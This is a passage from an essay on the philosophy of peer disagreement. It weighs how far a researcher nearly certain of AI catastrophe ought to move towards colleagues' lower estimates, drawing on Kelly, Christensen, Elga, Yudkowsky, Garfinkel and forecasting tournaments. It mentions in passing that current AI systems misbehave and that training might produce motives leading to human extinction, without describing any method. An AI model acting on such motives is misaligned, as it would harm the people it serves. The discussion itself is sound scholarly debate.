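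Double counting is a further risk when people report credences they have already adjusted for other people's views. Suppose Adam's credence is 0.8, and Beatrice moves from 0.4 to 0.6 because of him. Charlie, whose own reading gives 0.4, then averages all three and gets 0.6. The average of their independent impressions is 0.53, so Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. Before using a colleague's figure of 10%, the pessimist should find out whether it reflects only his own reading of the arguments or already allows for views like hers.

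### Epistemic modesty about AI risk

Some people already form their views on AI this way. In the LessWrong forum post *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a PhD researcher who studies whether anyone can quantify AI risks notes that whatever view seems right at the moment keeps changing with the latest thing read, and that many people who know more and are at least as clever disagree with it. The post puts the chance of a permanent catastrophe between 0.1% and 95%, supposing that AI matches people at tasks such as research, strategy and manipulation within 10 to 40 years.

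The writer says that estimate would change in response to the opinion of an expert who has clearly considered the other side's arguments, especially one who breaks with close associates. Another MIRI researcher agreeing with Yudkowsky would count for little. Concessions count for more, and the upper end of the range is as high as it is partly because many sceptics seem to accept much of the case for concern. A technical argument would change the estimate only if it came with an explanation of why the experts on the other side haven't properly considered it.

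A range this wide doesn't give a single probability, but any average across it is at most 95%, so deferring to the experts all but rules out a near-certain estimate. This reasoning fits someone who knows less than the experts. It doesn't apply unchanged to a researcher who has worked on the problem for twenty years, because she would be moving towards her equals rather than deferring to people who know more.

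### Whether conciliationism undermines itself

Many philosophers reject conciliationism. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that anyone who believes the equal weight view must lower their credence in it once they see that their peers don't share it. A pessimist might reasonably ask why she should give up a well-supported estimate because of a rule that its supporters can't firmly believe.

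That alone doesn't make the rule false, since people's evidence can mislead them about true claims. The difficulty is that doubting the rule affects other beliefs. In an example from Christensen's *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty*, Alma has a credence of 0.9 in physicalism, roughly the view that the mind is entirely physical. She meets Bento, a peer who rejects it, and moves to 0.5. Bento then tells her that he also rejects conciliationism, so she drops to 0.5 on that too. She now thinks there is an even chance that 0.5 was the right response on physicalism or that she should have stayed at 0.9, so on average she expects the rational credence to be 0.7. If she moves to 0.7, she breaks the conciliationist rule, and if she stays at 0.5, she holds a credence that she expects to be too low.

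Conciliationism gives odd results when it is itself the disputed claim. In the 2013 paper, Christensen describes Connie, who starts with a credence of 0.99 in conciliationism and drops to 0.5 after talking to a steadfast peer. If she then repeatedly weights the credence each rule prescribes by how likely she thinks the rule is to be correct, she goes back up to about 0.75, then down to 0.62, and settles near two thirds. The more she believes conciliationism, the more this procedure lowers her confidence in it.

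In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) concluded that unrestricted conciliationism fails, because a method that can recommend a rival over itself gives incompatible instructions. He proposes conciliating about everything except disagreement itself. He knows this looks like special pleading, and imagines a reader complaining that *Consumer Reports* is strict about toasters but has rated itself the best consumer magazine for 28 years running. He replies that every fundamental method must favour itself in this way to be consistent. Christensen objects that the philosophical reasoning behind Elga's exception is as fallible as any other. To be certain of it while excellent philosophers disagree, you would have to believe that you were either unusually reliable on this one subject or lucky.

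Other philosophers have tried to defend conciliationism without Elga's certainty. Pittard argued in 2015, as Christensen summarises him, that a conciliationist who meets disagreement about conciliationism must violate either the view or the reasoning behind it, so she may rationally refuse to compromise on that question. Fleisher, in *How to Endorse Conciliationism*, distinguishes believing a theory from endorsing it, which he treats as a separate attitude with its own rules. Lewis exempts the rules of modesty from modesty, and admits that this is inelegant.

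Christensen argued in 2013 that ideals of rationality can conflict. One ideal is to respect evidence of your own mistakes, and another is to match your confidence to what you think the evidence supports. Alma can't fully satisfy both, but both still apply to her.

He later argued that conciliationists needn't concede even that much, because it can be rational to hold a belief that you think is irrational. He imagines Chen, who has strong evidence that she has taken a drug that makes people get 90% of logic problems wrong. She works through an argument, gets the answer "invalid", and sensibly concludes that it is probably valid. But if it is valid, a perfect reasoner with the same evidence about the drug would have got "valid", allowed for the drug and concluded "invalid". Chen therefore thinks that a perfect reasoner would not hold her belief, but she has no reason to give it up, because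 she also thinks it is probably true.

The objection also applies to views that almost nobody wants to abandon. Christensen's example is a principle he calls Minimal Humility. Suppose you decide something after ten minutes' thought, then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have thought about it at length and have independently and unanimously concluded the opposite. Under the principle, you should become less confident. People could disagree about Minimal Humility too, so the objection applies to it as well. A pessimist who uses the objection to dismiss her colleagues would also have to reject Minimal Humility and the doctor's reasons for doubting her diagnosis.

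Philosophers still disagree about conciliationism. In *No Hope for Conciliationism* (2024), Dixon argued against it again, claiming that philosophers should abandon the view if it is almost certainly hopeless. *More hope for conciliationism* defends it as the likely consequence of letting higher-order evidence affect ordinary beliefs at all. Christensen told the interview site 3:16 that he is significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if every excellent epistemologist endorsed it, but that he suspects he is still a bit more confident than it permits.

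Doubting conciliationism doesn't restore a near-certain estimate. Suppose the equal weight view would put the pessimist at 74.5%, the steadfast view would leave her at 99%, and she thinks each view is equally likely to be correct. Weighting the two figures by those probabilities gives about 87%. To end up at 95%, she would have to be about 84% sure of the steadfast view. Connie's case shows that this kind of weighting gives bad results when the dispute is about the rule itself, but this dispute is about AI.

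### Whether any conviction would survive

A second objection, which Elga raises against his own view, is that conciliationism would leave people with hardly any views on contested questions. On a difficult issue your peers will hold many different positions, and if you weigh them all equally, you must think each one unlikely to be right, including your own. The blog post *Epistemic modesty*, published a few days after Lewis's essay, raises the further worry that if one equally good judge can bring you from 80% down to 50%, the opinions of billions of people should overwhelm your own, and no rational person could ever defy a consensus. Allowing for possible flaws in your own reasoning also seems to lead to a regress. The corrected reasoning might be flawed too, so you correct it again, and so on until you believe very little.

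Elga replies that people have fewer peers on contested questions than they think, because those who disagree with them about one issue often disagree about related ones too. Where someone does have 99 peers who have judged independently, he accepts the result. If 99 people as good at arithmetic as you all get the same answer, and it differs from yours, you should become extremely confident in theirs.

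Lewis accepts more of the consequence, and thinks people should have little confidence in any answer when experts are divided. But his method still allows extreme credences when informed opinion is itself extreme. The credences he reaches with it include 0.1 for theism, one in 100,000 for cold fusion ever having occurred and one in a million for extrasensory perception. The method would allow a 99% estimate of doom if most people who had studied the question agreed, but surveys of AI and safety researchers suggest that few of them do.

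The pessimist would also give up less than the objection implies. At 75% she would still think catastrophe three times as likely as not. Her colleagues have to revise their estimates too, and a peer at 10% who gave her estimate of 99% equal weight would end up at about 55%.

### How much weight is enough

The pessimist needs only Christensen's argument from error to conclude that her peers' dissent should lower her estimate, and that argument is compatible with giving her own judgment extra weight. She needs the equal weight view to conclude that she should move halfway to a peer's estimate, or give her own judgment no more weight than any one colleague's. Without that view, nine colleagues at 30% wouldn't have to bring her down to 37%, and she could still think they were more likely than she was to have made the mistake.

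A researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99% can move away from near-certainty without giving a peer's view equal weight. If she averages her estimate with a peer's 50%, she falls below 95% once his view gets slightly more than 8% of the weight. If she averages the logarithms of their odds instead, his view needs about 36%. With three quarters of the weight on her own judgment, she ends up at about 87% by the first method and about 97% by the second.

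## The case for holding firm

Both kinds of averaging use only the researchers' estimates and the weight given to each, so the arguments for doom count only through their effect on those estimates. Philosophers who defend holding firm think this leaves out something important. They disagree about what, and their answers differ widely on how close a pessimist could stay to an estimate of 99%.

### When only the original evidence counts

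In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Kelly considers two people who know the same evidence and are equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias, but one believes a hypothesis and the other denies it. Advocates of compromise usually argue that neither may favour their own view, because both are equally well placed to judge. Kelly replies that this was true before they judged the evidence, but one of them may then have judged it better. A person who holds firm has to assume only that she did better this time, just as someone who wins a chess game against an equally skilled opponent needn't claim to be the stronger player.

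The comparison has a gap, because chess players can see who won. Two researchers who disagree about doom can't.

Kelly also questions whether actual disagreement should matter. Philosophers have long been split over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two. He imagines a world with the same arguments in which everyone who has studied the puzzle happens to favour one box. A student there would have no better reason to favour one box than a student here, because the arguments for two boxes would be just as good. If a tyrant had killed all the one-boxers, the resulting agreement would not be evidence for taking two boxes either. By the same reasoning, the case for expecting AI catastrophe is equally strong whether optimists stay in the field or leave it.

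But Kelly stipulates that chance or murder explains the agreement in his imagined worlds. A pessimist can't rule out that her colleagues are unconvinced because the arguments are weaker than she thinks.

Kelly also used car insurance as a comparison. An insurer charges teenagers more because they are more reckless on average, but if it knew exactly how a particular teenager drove, it could ignore his age. Similarly, a colleague's opinion might tell you nothing more once you have all the evidence behind it. Kelly didn't consider this decisive. The insurer in his example knows how the teenager drives, whereas a researcher who has all the evidence can still be wrong about what it supports.

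If Kelly's 2005 view is right and the arguments for doom support 99%, the pessimist may keep her estimate whatever her colleagues think. Her sincere belief that the arguments support 99% isn't enough. If they support 60%, she was already unreasonable before anyone disagreed with her, and if they support 10%, the colleague at 10% is the one who may hold firm. To find out whether she may keep her estimate, she has to settle whether the arguments support near-certainty, which is what she and her colleagues disagree about. *Persistent disagreement* makes the general objection that, on Kelly's view, nobody can work out which of two people is rational without working out which of them is right. The pessimist therefore can't offer her own rationality as a reason to think she is right.

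Kelly himself thought that people are extremely fallible in judging what their evidence supports, and that disagreement among well-informed people makes this easier to see. A 99% estimate leaves very little room for that fallibility.

### When peers' opinions count as well

Kelly later changed his mind. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), he accepted that a peer's opinion usually bears on the disputed question, even for someone who has seen all the peer's evidence. On his total evidence view, what a person should believe depends on both the original evidence and people's opinions about it.

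He still rejected the equal weight view, because it lets those opinions completely override the original evidence. Suppose one peer is at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, and the evidence supports 0.2. If both move to 0.5, the peer who judged the evidence correctly has to move as far as the one who misjudged it. Or suppose the evidence supports 0.3, but one peer arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. The equal weight view makes their average, 0.8, the reasonable credence, although neither has a good argument for it. Two pessimists at 97% and 99% who had both misread the arguments could settle on 98% in the same way.

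Kelly also uses a case of near-certainty to argue that the original evidence isn't all that matters. A mathematician proves a famous conjecture. The proof is sound, and recognising this makes her practically certain of the result. A colleague then examines the proof carefully and declares it unsound. Three more colleagues, consulted separately, reach the same verdict, and eventually the entire profession agrees with them. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain. He adds that the first colleague's verdict must already have counted for something, because if she could ignore it entirely, she could ignore the second for the same reason, and so on for everyone else's.

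Kelly considers a genuine proof about as strong as evidence can be, and in Kelly's example a person's proof keeps some of its force after her colleagues reject it. The case for doom is a looser argument. It includes claims about how training shapes motives, what a superintelligence could do and how companies and governments will behave, and a person can doubt any of these without making a logical error. If even a sound proof can't justify practical certainty against a united profession, less opposition should be enough to undermine practical certainty about doom. But the pessimist's colleagues are not united against her, since many of them agree that the danger is serious. Kelly's example shows that disagreement can make near-certainty unjustified even when a person is right, but it doesn't show how much disagreement that takes.

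Kelly argues that when two peers are equally confident of opposite answers, both should be less confident than the original evidence alone would make them, because adding their opinions leaves a greater share of the total evidence supporting agnosticism. This reason is weak because equal and opposite pieces of evidence can cancel out. If one independent piece of evidence triples the odds of doom and another divides them by three, a researcher who started at 99 to 1 is back at 99 to 1. The mathematician's case suggests a better reason to be less confident, since a peer's dissent makes it more likely that the researcher misjudged the original evidence.

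As more peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more and the original evidence counts for less, provided the peers judged independently. Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost all philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between analytic truths (roughly, those true because of what their words mean) and synthetic ones, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. A student who believes something because his teacher does adds nothing to the teacher's opinion. A pessimist may therefore discount ten optimists who got their optimism from the same mentor, but she has to equally discount pessimists who got their views from Yudkowsky.

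A pessimist should also ask whether she would still be one if she had started her career somewhere else. Vavova argues in *Rational Humility and Other Epistemic Killjoys* (2010) that learning you would have believed otherwise with a different background is sometimes evidence of a mistake, and that you should then become less confident.

Elga's argument about a long run of disputes assumed that you were 70% confident of being right in each one. Kelly replies that the total evidence view doesn't entitle you to the same confidence in every dispute, because how confident you can reasonably be depends on the evidence in each. If you did judge the evidence better in most of them, Kelly thinks you may conclude from those disputes alone that your friend is not your peer.

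Kelly imagines a member of a seminar who seems sensible at the first meeting but spends the term defending what look like flimsy arguments and answering objections weakly. It is reasonable to stop regarding him as a peer if his answers really are weak, but less so if they seem weak only because you are too dogmatic to appreciate them. Kelly admits that the two situations can feel the same from the inside. A pessimist who has found the optimists' replies unconvincing for ten years could be in either one.

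### A share larger than the bill

Sometimes the original evidence overwhelms a peer's opinion, as when Christensen's friend announces a share larger than the whole bill. Christensen justified dismissing her answer with his common-sense check. Kelly argues more simply that the total rules out a $450 share, so it would be unreasonable to give that figure significant credence, even if a peer arrived at it.

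Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement’s epistemic significance*, argues that the force of a disagreement depends on how much justified confidence a person has in the disputed belief and on what she knows about her own situation. Besong, in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, explains how the two work together. Suppose you have been eating at a restaurant for 15 years, and a friend whose memory is normally as good as yours insists that it is somewhere else. You know that you aren't exhausted, depressed or suffering side effects from medication, but you don't know all of this about your friend. Because your belief is so well supported, it is more reasonable to think something is wrong with him than that you are mistaken. You may then keep your belief and stop treating him as a peer on this question.

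This would protect a 99% estimate if the case for doom were as clear as the restaurant's location. But Lackey requires the confidence to be justified, and whether the arguments justify 99% is again the point in dispute. The appeal to what a person knows about herself doesn't transfer well either. Tiredness might explain a friend's mistake at dinner, but it can't explain why dozens of colleagues have given much lower estimates for years and defended them against criticism.

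Besong thinks Lackey's account fails even where high confidence is justified. In his main example, Keith sees a man leave a library with a book hidden under his coat. Keith is sure the man is Tom Grabit, whom he knows from his classes. When Keith calls out Tom's name, the man runs away. Keith's colleague Terence, who knows Tom equally well, disagrees. Tom had told Terence he would be at a conference thousands of miles away, and Terence has heard that Tom has an identical twin. On the most natural reading of Lackey's account, Keith may stay as confident as before because he knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's. Besong calls this implausibly dogmatic, since Keith can't tell whether he saw Tom or the twin.

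A benign model can play the same role for a pessimist as the twin does for Keith. If Barnett and his colleagues are right that AI systems misbehave for recognisably human reasons, the same misbehaviour could occur in a world where doom is unlikely. Knowing that she is well rested and thinking clearly doesn't help the pessimist rule out that possibility.

Besong also considers a weaker account from the philosopher Michael Bergmann, on which self-knowledge protects a confident belief only when the most rational response to a disagreement is to think the other person mistaken. Besong finds this more plausible than Lackey's account but objects that it leaves open when that condition holds. A pessimist who relied on Bergmann's account would still have to show that thinking her colleagues mistaken is the most rational response.

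Vavova argues that high confidence can make disagreement more significant. How much a disagreement matters depends largely on whether you had reason to expect it, and you shouldn't expect disagreement about claims that deserve high confidence. If the arguments for doom justified 99% confidence, most capable people who studied them should be nearly certain too.

Suppose the pessimist is 99% sure that she has read the arguments correctly. If she has, she expects nine in ten capable readers to be nearly certain of catastrophe too, and if she hasn't, only one in ten. Meeting one capable reader who isn't nearly certain then raises the chance that she has misread the arguments from 1% to about 8%. If she would put the chance of catastrophe at 30% had she misread them, her overall estimate falls to about 93%. The numbers are invented, but they show how confidence in an argument can make a single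 dissenter more troubling.

A $450 share is unexpected too, but a joke or a momentary lapse would explain it. The pessimist could say she never expected most capable people to follow the argument, but she would then need evidence for this besides their disagreement with her.

### Judging from the inside

Conciliationists often compare people to thermometers, and nobody should trust a reading more because the thermometer is their own. The philosopher David Enoch objected in 2010 that a person can't treat herself as just one "truthometer" among many, because she has to decide from her own point of view how far to trust each one. A pessimist takes the coming catastrophe to be a fact about the world rather than a reading on her own instrument. When a colleague denies it, her reason for thinking him mistaken is that catastrophe is coming, not that she believes it.

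This is a good answer to the charge that holding firm is just favouritism towards oneself, but it doesn't establish how firmly the pessimist may hold her view. The colleague at 10% also has a point of view, from which she seems to have made the mistake. People can also doubt their own judgment without stepping outside it. Ash still gets her own answer to the logic problem but trusts Violet's instead, and the doctor who may have taken the drug asks someone to check the dose. Enoch accepted that a peer's disagreement can be a reason to become less confident. His argument would let the pessimist favour her own reading, but she could do that at 85% as well as at 99%.

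### Yudkowsky against modesty

Yudkowsky argued against epistemic modesty in 2017, eight years before his book with Soares. As he describes it, modest people reason that most people who think their methods are unusually good are wrong, so anyone who thinks this of her own methods should assume she is as unreliable as that group as a whole.

He objected that this discards information, because someone estimating her own accuracy should consider everything she knows about her methods. That might include the fact that she knows Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, and has practised techniques for correcting common biases. He thought modest people would have her replace all this with the single fact that she thinks well of her own methods.

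He argued that the same rule would make people doubt that they are awake. People who are dreaming often believe they are awake. If a third of the moments when people believe this occur in dreams, the rule implies that you should think there is a one-in-three chance that you are asleep now. Yudkowsky replied that people who are awake can use their evidence that they are awake, even if dreamers would reach the wrong conclusion by similar reasoning.

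Yudkowsky also questioned a defender of modesty about belief in God. The man had suggested that people treat every brain as a receiver that produces opinions, without assuming that their own is better than average. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't believe in God, since most people's receivers produce that belief. The man answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky thought this conceded the point, because anyone who overrules the majority about God is already using his own judgment about when to defer, and might use it on other questions. Deferring only to experts doesn't avoid the problem, since people have to choose the experts. If an atheist may defer to members of the US National Academy of Sciences, most of whom don't believe in God, a believer may defer to priests.

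Advocates of modesty reply by asking what would happen if a crackpot said the same thing. Yudkowsky answered with a programmers' saying that nobody will ever design a language in which it is difficult to write bad code. Because a crackpot can misuse any rule of reasoning, he saw no point in designing rules to prevent it. He accepted that ideal reasoners who began with the same assumptions would end up agreeing, but only because each followed the evidence, not because any tried to compromise.

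These are strong objections to giving everyone's opinion equal weight, but the equal weight view applies only to peers. Yudkowsky hesitates to disagree with a few colleagues whose judgment he has learned to trust. Knowing Bayes's rule may set a pessimist apart from the general public, but not from colleagues who also know it, have read the same papers and put the probability of catastrophe at 30%. To hold firm against them, she would need evidence they lack, just as people who are awake have evidence that dreamers lack.

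Yudkowsky's answer to the question about crackpots does not address whether a researcher's feeling that she has seen what others missed is evidence that she has read the arguments correctly. It is no evidence if researchers who have misread the arguments feel just as sure.

Yudkowsky said he would take modesty much more seriously if he saw modest people outperforming him and others. A reader pointed to forecasting tournaments, in which a careful combination of many people's forecasts beats almost every individual. Another reader answered that the tournaments had also identified "superforecasters", who do better than the average participant year after year. Both results are consistent with giving some people's forecasts more weight, but superforecasters proved their accuracy on questions whose answers became known, and nobody has a comparable record of predicting whether superintelligence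 will kill everyone.

### Disagreement as a sign of an immature field

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the objection that experts disagree in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, published on their book's website. They advise readers to look at the arguments on both sides and judge for themselves, and to treat any explanation of why the disagreement persists as an afterthought. This is good advice for newcomers, who need to form an independent impression, but it is less useful to researchers who have all read the arguments already and reached different conclusions.

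Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in passing that experts disagree about the danger because AI is still at a stage like alchemy. Three scientists received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for research that helped start the modern AI boom. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are outspoken about the dangers of superintelligence, while the third, Yann LeCun, dismisses them. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where they think practically every scientist would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic.

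Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in most fields, immaturity is a sign of safety. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb, because nobody can build one without understanding how it works. But AI companies can grow more and more capable systems without understanding them. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that expert disagreement doesn't establish their book's thesis. They claim that it fits an immature field better than a mature one, and that it should worry people.

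The field's immaturity is a reason to worry, because engineers who don't understand what they are building are more likely to have a serious accident. A researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% because she trusted the field's competence might reasonably raise her estimate. Immaturity is a much worse reason for staying at 99%, because the prediction that AI systems trained by present methods will almost certainly have motives that lead to human extinction comes from the same immature field. If a pessimist would be at 99% were the best argument for catastrophe sound, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it is badly wrong, she can hold an overall estimate of 95% only if she would still put the chance of catastrophe at about 79% when the argument fails.

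A pessimist could answer that some confident predictions require very little understanding. Someone can be nearly certain that a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing how the lottery machine works. Similarly, if only a tiny share of the motives that training might produce would leave humanity alive, not knowing which ones it will produce is a reason for pessimism. But lottery players know roughly how many tickets there are, whereas researchers disagree about how far training narrows the range of possible motives. Barnett and his colleagues think it narrows the range a great deal, and the pessimist would need to be nearly certain that they are wrong about a question the field may be too immature to settle.

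## Deciding who counts as a peer

Under the equal weight view, a pessimist has to give a colleague's estimate as much weight as her own only if she regards him as a peer. If the people who estimate 10% and 30% are worse judges of AI risk than she is, she can discount their estimates and stay close to 99% without violating conciliationism. But the independence principle requires her to show that they are worse judges without using the reasoning that led her to 99%, because otherwise anyone could disqualify a critic just by disagreeing with him.

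A colleague can be as intelligent, thorough and well informed as the pessimist without being her peer on this question. Elga thinks it would be odd to call him a peer if she expects him to be the one who is wrong whenever they disagree about AI.

The pessimist also has to judge her colleague "before" the dispute, although she may have made up her mind about AI years before they met. Elga's solution is to leave some considerations out. If your opinion of Jennifer Lopez comes partly from meeting her and partly from the tabloids, you can ask what you would think of her without the tabloids. In the same way, the pessimist can ask how good a judge her colleague would seem if she left out her own case for doom and his reply to it.

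### Four things she can check

Nobody can score estimates of AI catastrophe in time to use the results. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to compare forecasts. If it survives for decades without building superintelligence, a 99% estimate that was conditional on superintelligence will still be untested. Even a clear outcome would test each person's probability only once. The pessimist therefore has to judge her colleagues by something other than their record of predicting catastrophe.

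She could look at how long they have worked on the problem. Someone who has studied it for twenty years has had more chances than a newcomer to meet objections and find mistakes, but also more time to become attached to a conclusion. People who find the case for doom weak have less reason to make a career of studying AI risk, so high estimates might be common among the researchers who have worked on it longest even if the case were weak. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, suspects that this selection may push up the average estimate among people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk.

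Knowledge of the arguments is easier to test. A researcher who is nearly certain of catastrophe can ask a colleague to state the case for it in his own words and say which premise he rejects. If he can't, she has good reason to discount his estimate, whatever his qualifications. A good answer shows that he knows what he is rejecting, but not that he has weighed it well. She also has to accept that someone can understand the case and remain unconvinced. Otherwise, she will count only people who agree with her as peers.

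Technical skill matters most for claims about how training works, because people who have trained large models know things about it that others don't. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe also depends on what a superintelligence could do and how governments and companies will behave, and skill with neural networks is little help with those questions. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all have that skill and still don't agree about the danger.

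Of these tests, only a forecasting record can be checked against outcomes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on long-term risks, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers. The institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. However, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants had underestimated how fast language models would improve at competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the superforecasters had underestimated this progress the most.

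A pessimist may fairly raise this objection to a sceptic who gives a low estimate because he expects AI to progress slowly. The objection does not apply to a colleague who expects fast progress and a good outcome, like the respondent to Bensinger's survey who thought artificial general intelligence very likely and still gave risk estimates of about 2%.

### When people disagree about everything nearby

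These tests would rule out newcomers, people who haven't read the arguments and people who keep getting AI progress wrong. Many of the safety researchers with much lower estimates would pass. Elga gives a different reason not to count some capable dissenters as peers.

His example is Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. Even leaving out her reasoning about abortion itself, Ann expects Beth to get it wrong, so she does not count Beth as a peer on abortion. The equal weight view then doesn't require Ann to move halfway toward Beth's opinion. If Ann thinks Beth is wrong often enough on related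 questions, the view even implies that she should become more confident when she learns that Beth disagrees.

One objection is that Ann is assuming she is right about souls and rights, when she could instead ask whether Beth is her peer on the whole cluster of questions. Elga replies that this has no answer, because Ann would have to set aside most of her moral and political outlook, and what remained would not contain a definite opinion of Beth's moral judgment. It would be like asking what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you set aside the fact that the Earth exists. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics and film criticism, but her view of how well those abilities predict good moral judgment also depends on her ethics.

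This is compatible with Elga's argument that a long run of disputes can't by itself show that you are the better judge, because that argument is about a friend you regard as a peer at the outset. Ann has no neutral starting point from which to count Beth as a peer. The argument still applies to a pessimist who respected a colleague's judgment until the two began to disagree about AI.

Views about AI form clusters too. People disagree about takeoff speed (how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it), generalisation (how far the behaviour a system learns in training carries over to unfamiliar situations) and corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off). The answer to one question affects how much the others matter. Someone who expects takeoff to last decades can tolerate some bad generalisation, because developers would have time to notice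 and fix it, while someone who expects it to take weeks thinks one uncorrectable system could be fatal. A person who thinks training generalises well will usually think developers can train a system to accept correction.

Yudkowsky and Barnett are close to being Ann and Beth. They disagree about what motives training produces, what the misbehaviour of current systems shows and whether humanity gets more than one try. Each could cite the other's work with current systems as evidence of his judgement, but they also disagree about whether such work is a good guide to superintelligence. If Yudkowsky set all these disputes aside, he might have no definite view of how well Barnett judges AI risk. The equal weight view would then not require him either to move towards Barnett's estimate or to keep his own, though he would still have to consider other evidence that his reasoning could be mistaken.

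The pessimist has far more common ground with many safety researchers. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo cited Christiano's published list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, and expected many other alignment researchers to share the agreements. Hubinger accepts that nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence. Elga says that two people who share much of their outlook and differ on only a few linked questions may well count each other as peers or nearly so, and the equal weight view then requires each to give the other's opinion significant weight. The argument from clusters therefore gives the pessimist less reason to discount colleagues who accept most of her premises than to discount the optimists furthest from her. Christiano accepted many of those premises, and his estimate was still 10–20% in 2023.

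### Yudkowsky's early predictions

Garfinkel wrote his post after Yudkowsky began saying publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. He argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky about the level of risk any more than to other smart people who have thought about it for a long time. He himself estimated the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

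He gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence. In 1999, at about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and thought people would almost certainly misuse it to destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. In 2001 he predicted that his small team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a likely future in which a few programmers in a basement had a deep insight and wrote an AI that improved its own code and soon took over the world. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, both of which have since been central to AI progress. Garfinkel added that Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising CYC, a project to build AI by entering common-sense knowledge by hand.

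The other examples are more open to dispute. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive despite their large gaps. He also thought Yudkowsky had relied too much on coherence arguments, which try to show that a capable agent must act as if it were maximising some goal. His last example was that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had not publicly taken these mistakes into account.

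One critic in the discussion compared the 1999 prediction to an embarrassing school essay and noted that Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2002. The critic also noted that the 2001 forecast included the words "only a guess". Garfinkel replied that most twenty-year-olds do not devote years to preventing an extinction they think is about ten years away. He thought the case was informative because it so closely resembled Yudkowsky's current confidence that a new technology will soon kill everyone.

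Garfinkel had called his examples "cherry-picked" from the start. He later explained that he had written down the ones that came to mind. He had first planned to present them as the main beliefs behind each stage of Yudkowsky's career, but he wasn't sure he could defend the claim that they were representative, so he dropped it. He also admitted that he had done little to weigh them against the reasons for trusting Yudkowsky, who had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone and had developed many of the original arguments. He said he might remove the example about coherence arguments. But he still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

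Only the forecasts from 1999 and 2001 have clearly failed. The 2008 scenario looks wrong about computing power, but the speed of takeoff is still in dispute. The examples about early risk arguments and coherence count as mistakes only if Garfinkel is right about the arguments, and the critic who defended Yudkowsky thought those arguments were sound. Under the independence principle, neither example can count for or against him. That leaves two bad forecasts from his youth and one that was at least partly wrong, chosen by someone who was looking for bad forecasts. They are weak evidence that he is a worse judge than his colleagues, but they make it harder for a pessimist to claim, based on his record, that he is a better one.

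Ngo objected that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. He considered Yudkowsky one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject, and said that people who break new ground will have mixed track records. In his view, researchers with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made any big claims. Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker doesn't necessarily give unusually trustworthy probabilities, and that it matters a great deal whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Ngo accepted that there was a good case that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but said he would correct for that and still give Yudkowsky's worldview considerable weight in decisions.

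Garfinkel has the stronger argument on the narrow question of who counts as a peer in estimating a probability. Originality is a good reason to read someone's work, but it doesn't show that their 99% is more accurate than a colleague's 30%. For the same reason, the pessimist can't justify dismissing colleagues for coming to the problem later or inventing none of the arguments.

Ngo also warned that comparing public forecasts favours people who report all-things-considered credences over people who report independent impressions. A pessimist could therefore excuse some of her bad predictions by saying they were only independent impressions. But if her 99% estimate is also an independent impression, she still has to take her colleagues' views into account before relying on it.

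### A forecast that both sides made in advance

If both sides state their probabilities before an event, critics can't pick out only the failed forecasts afterwards. Christiano and Yudkowsky did this once, in November 2021, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils in which about 8% of competitors win gold. Christiano published the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He put the chance of an AI reaching gold at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

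Christiano's terms required an AI, built before the contest, that could win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 under time limits like those for human competitors. Yudkowsky had spoken more loosely of the capability existing by the end of 2025. The difference worried traders on the prediction site Manifold, where the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve as "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader wanted to count a new model that could solve the previous year's problems. Christiano said his criterion was an AI built before the contest, and he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

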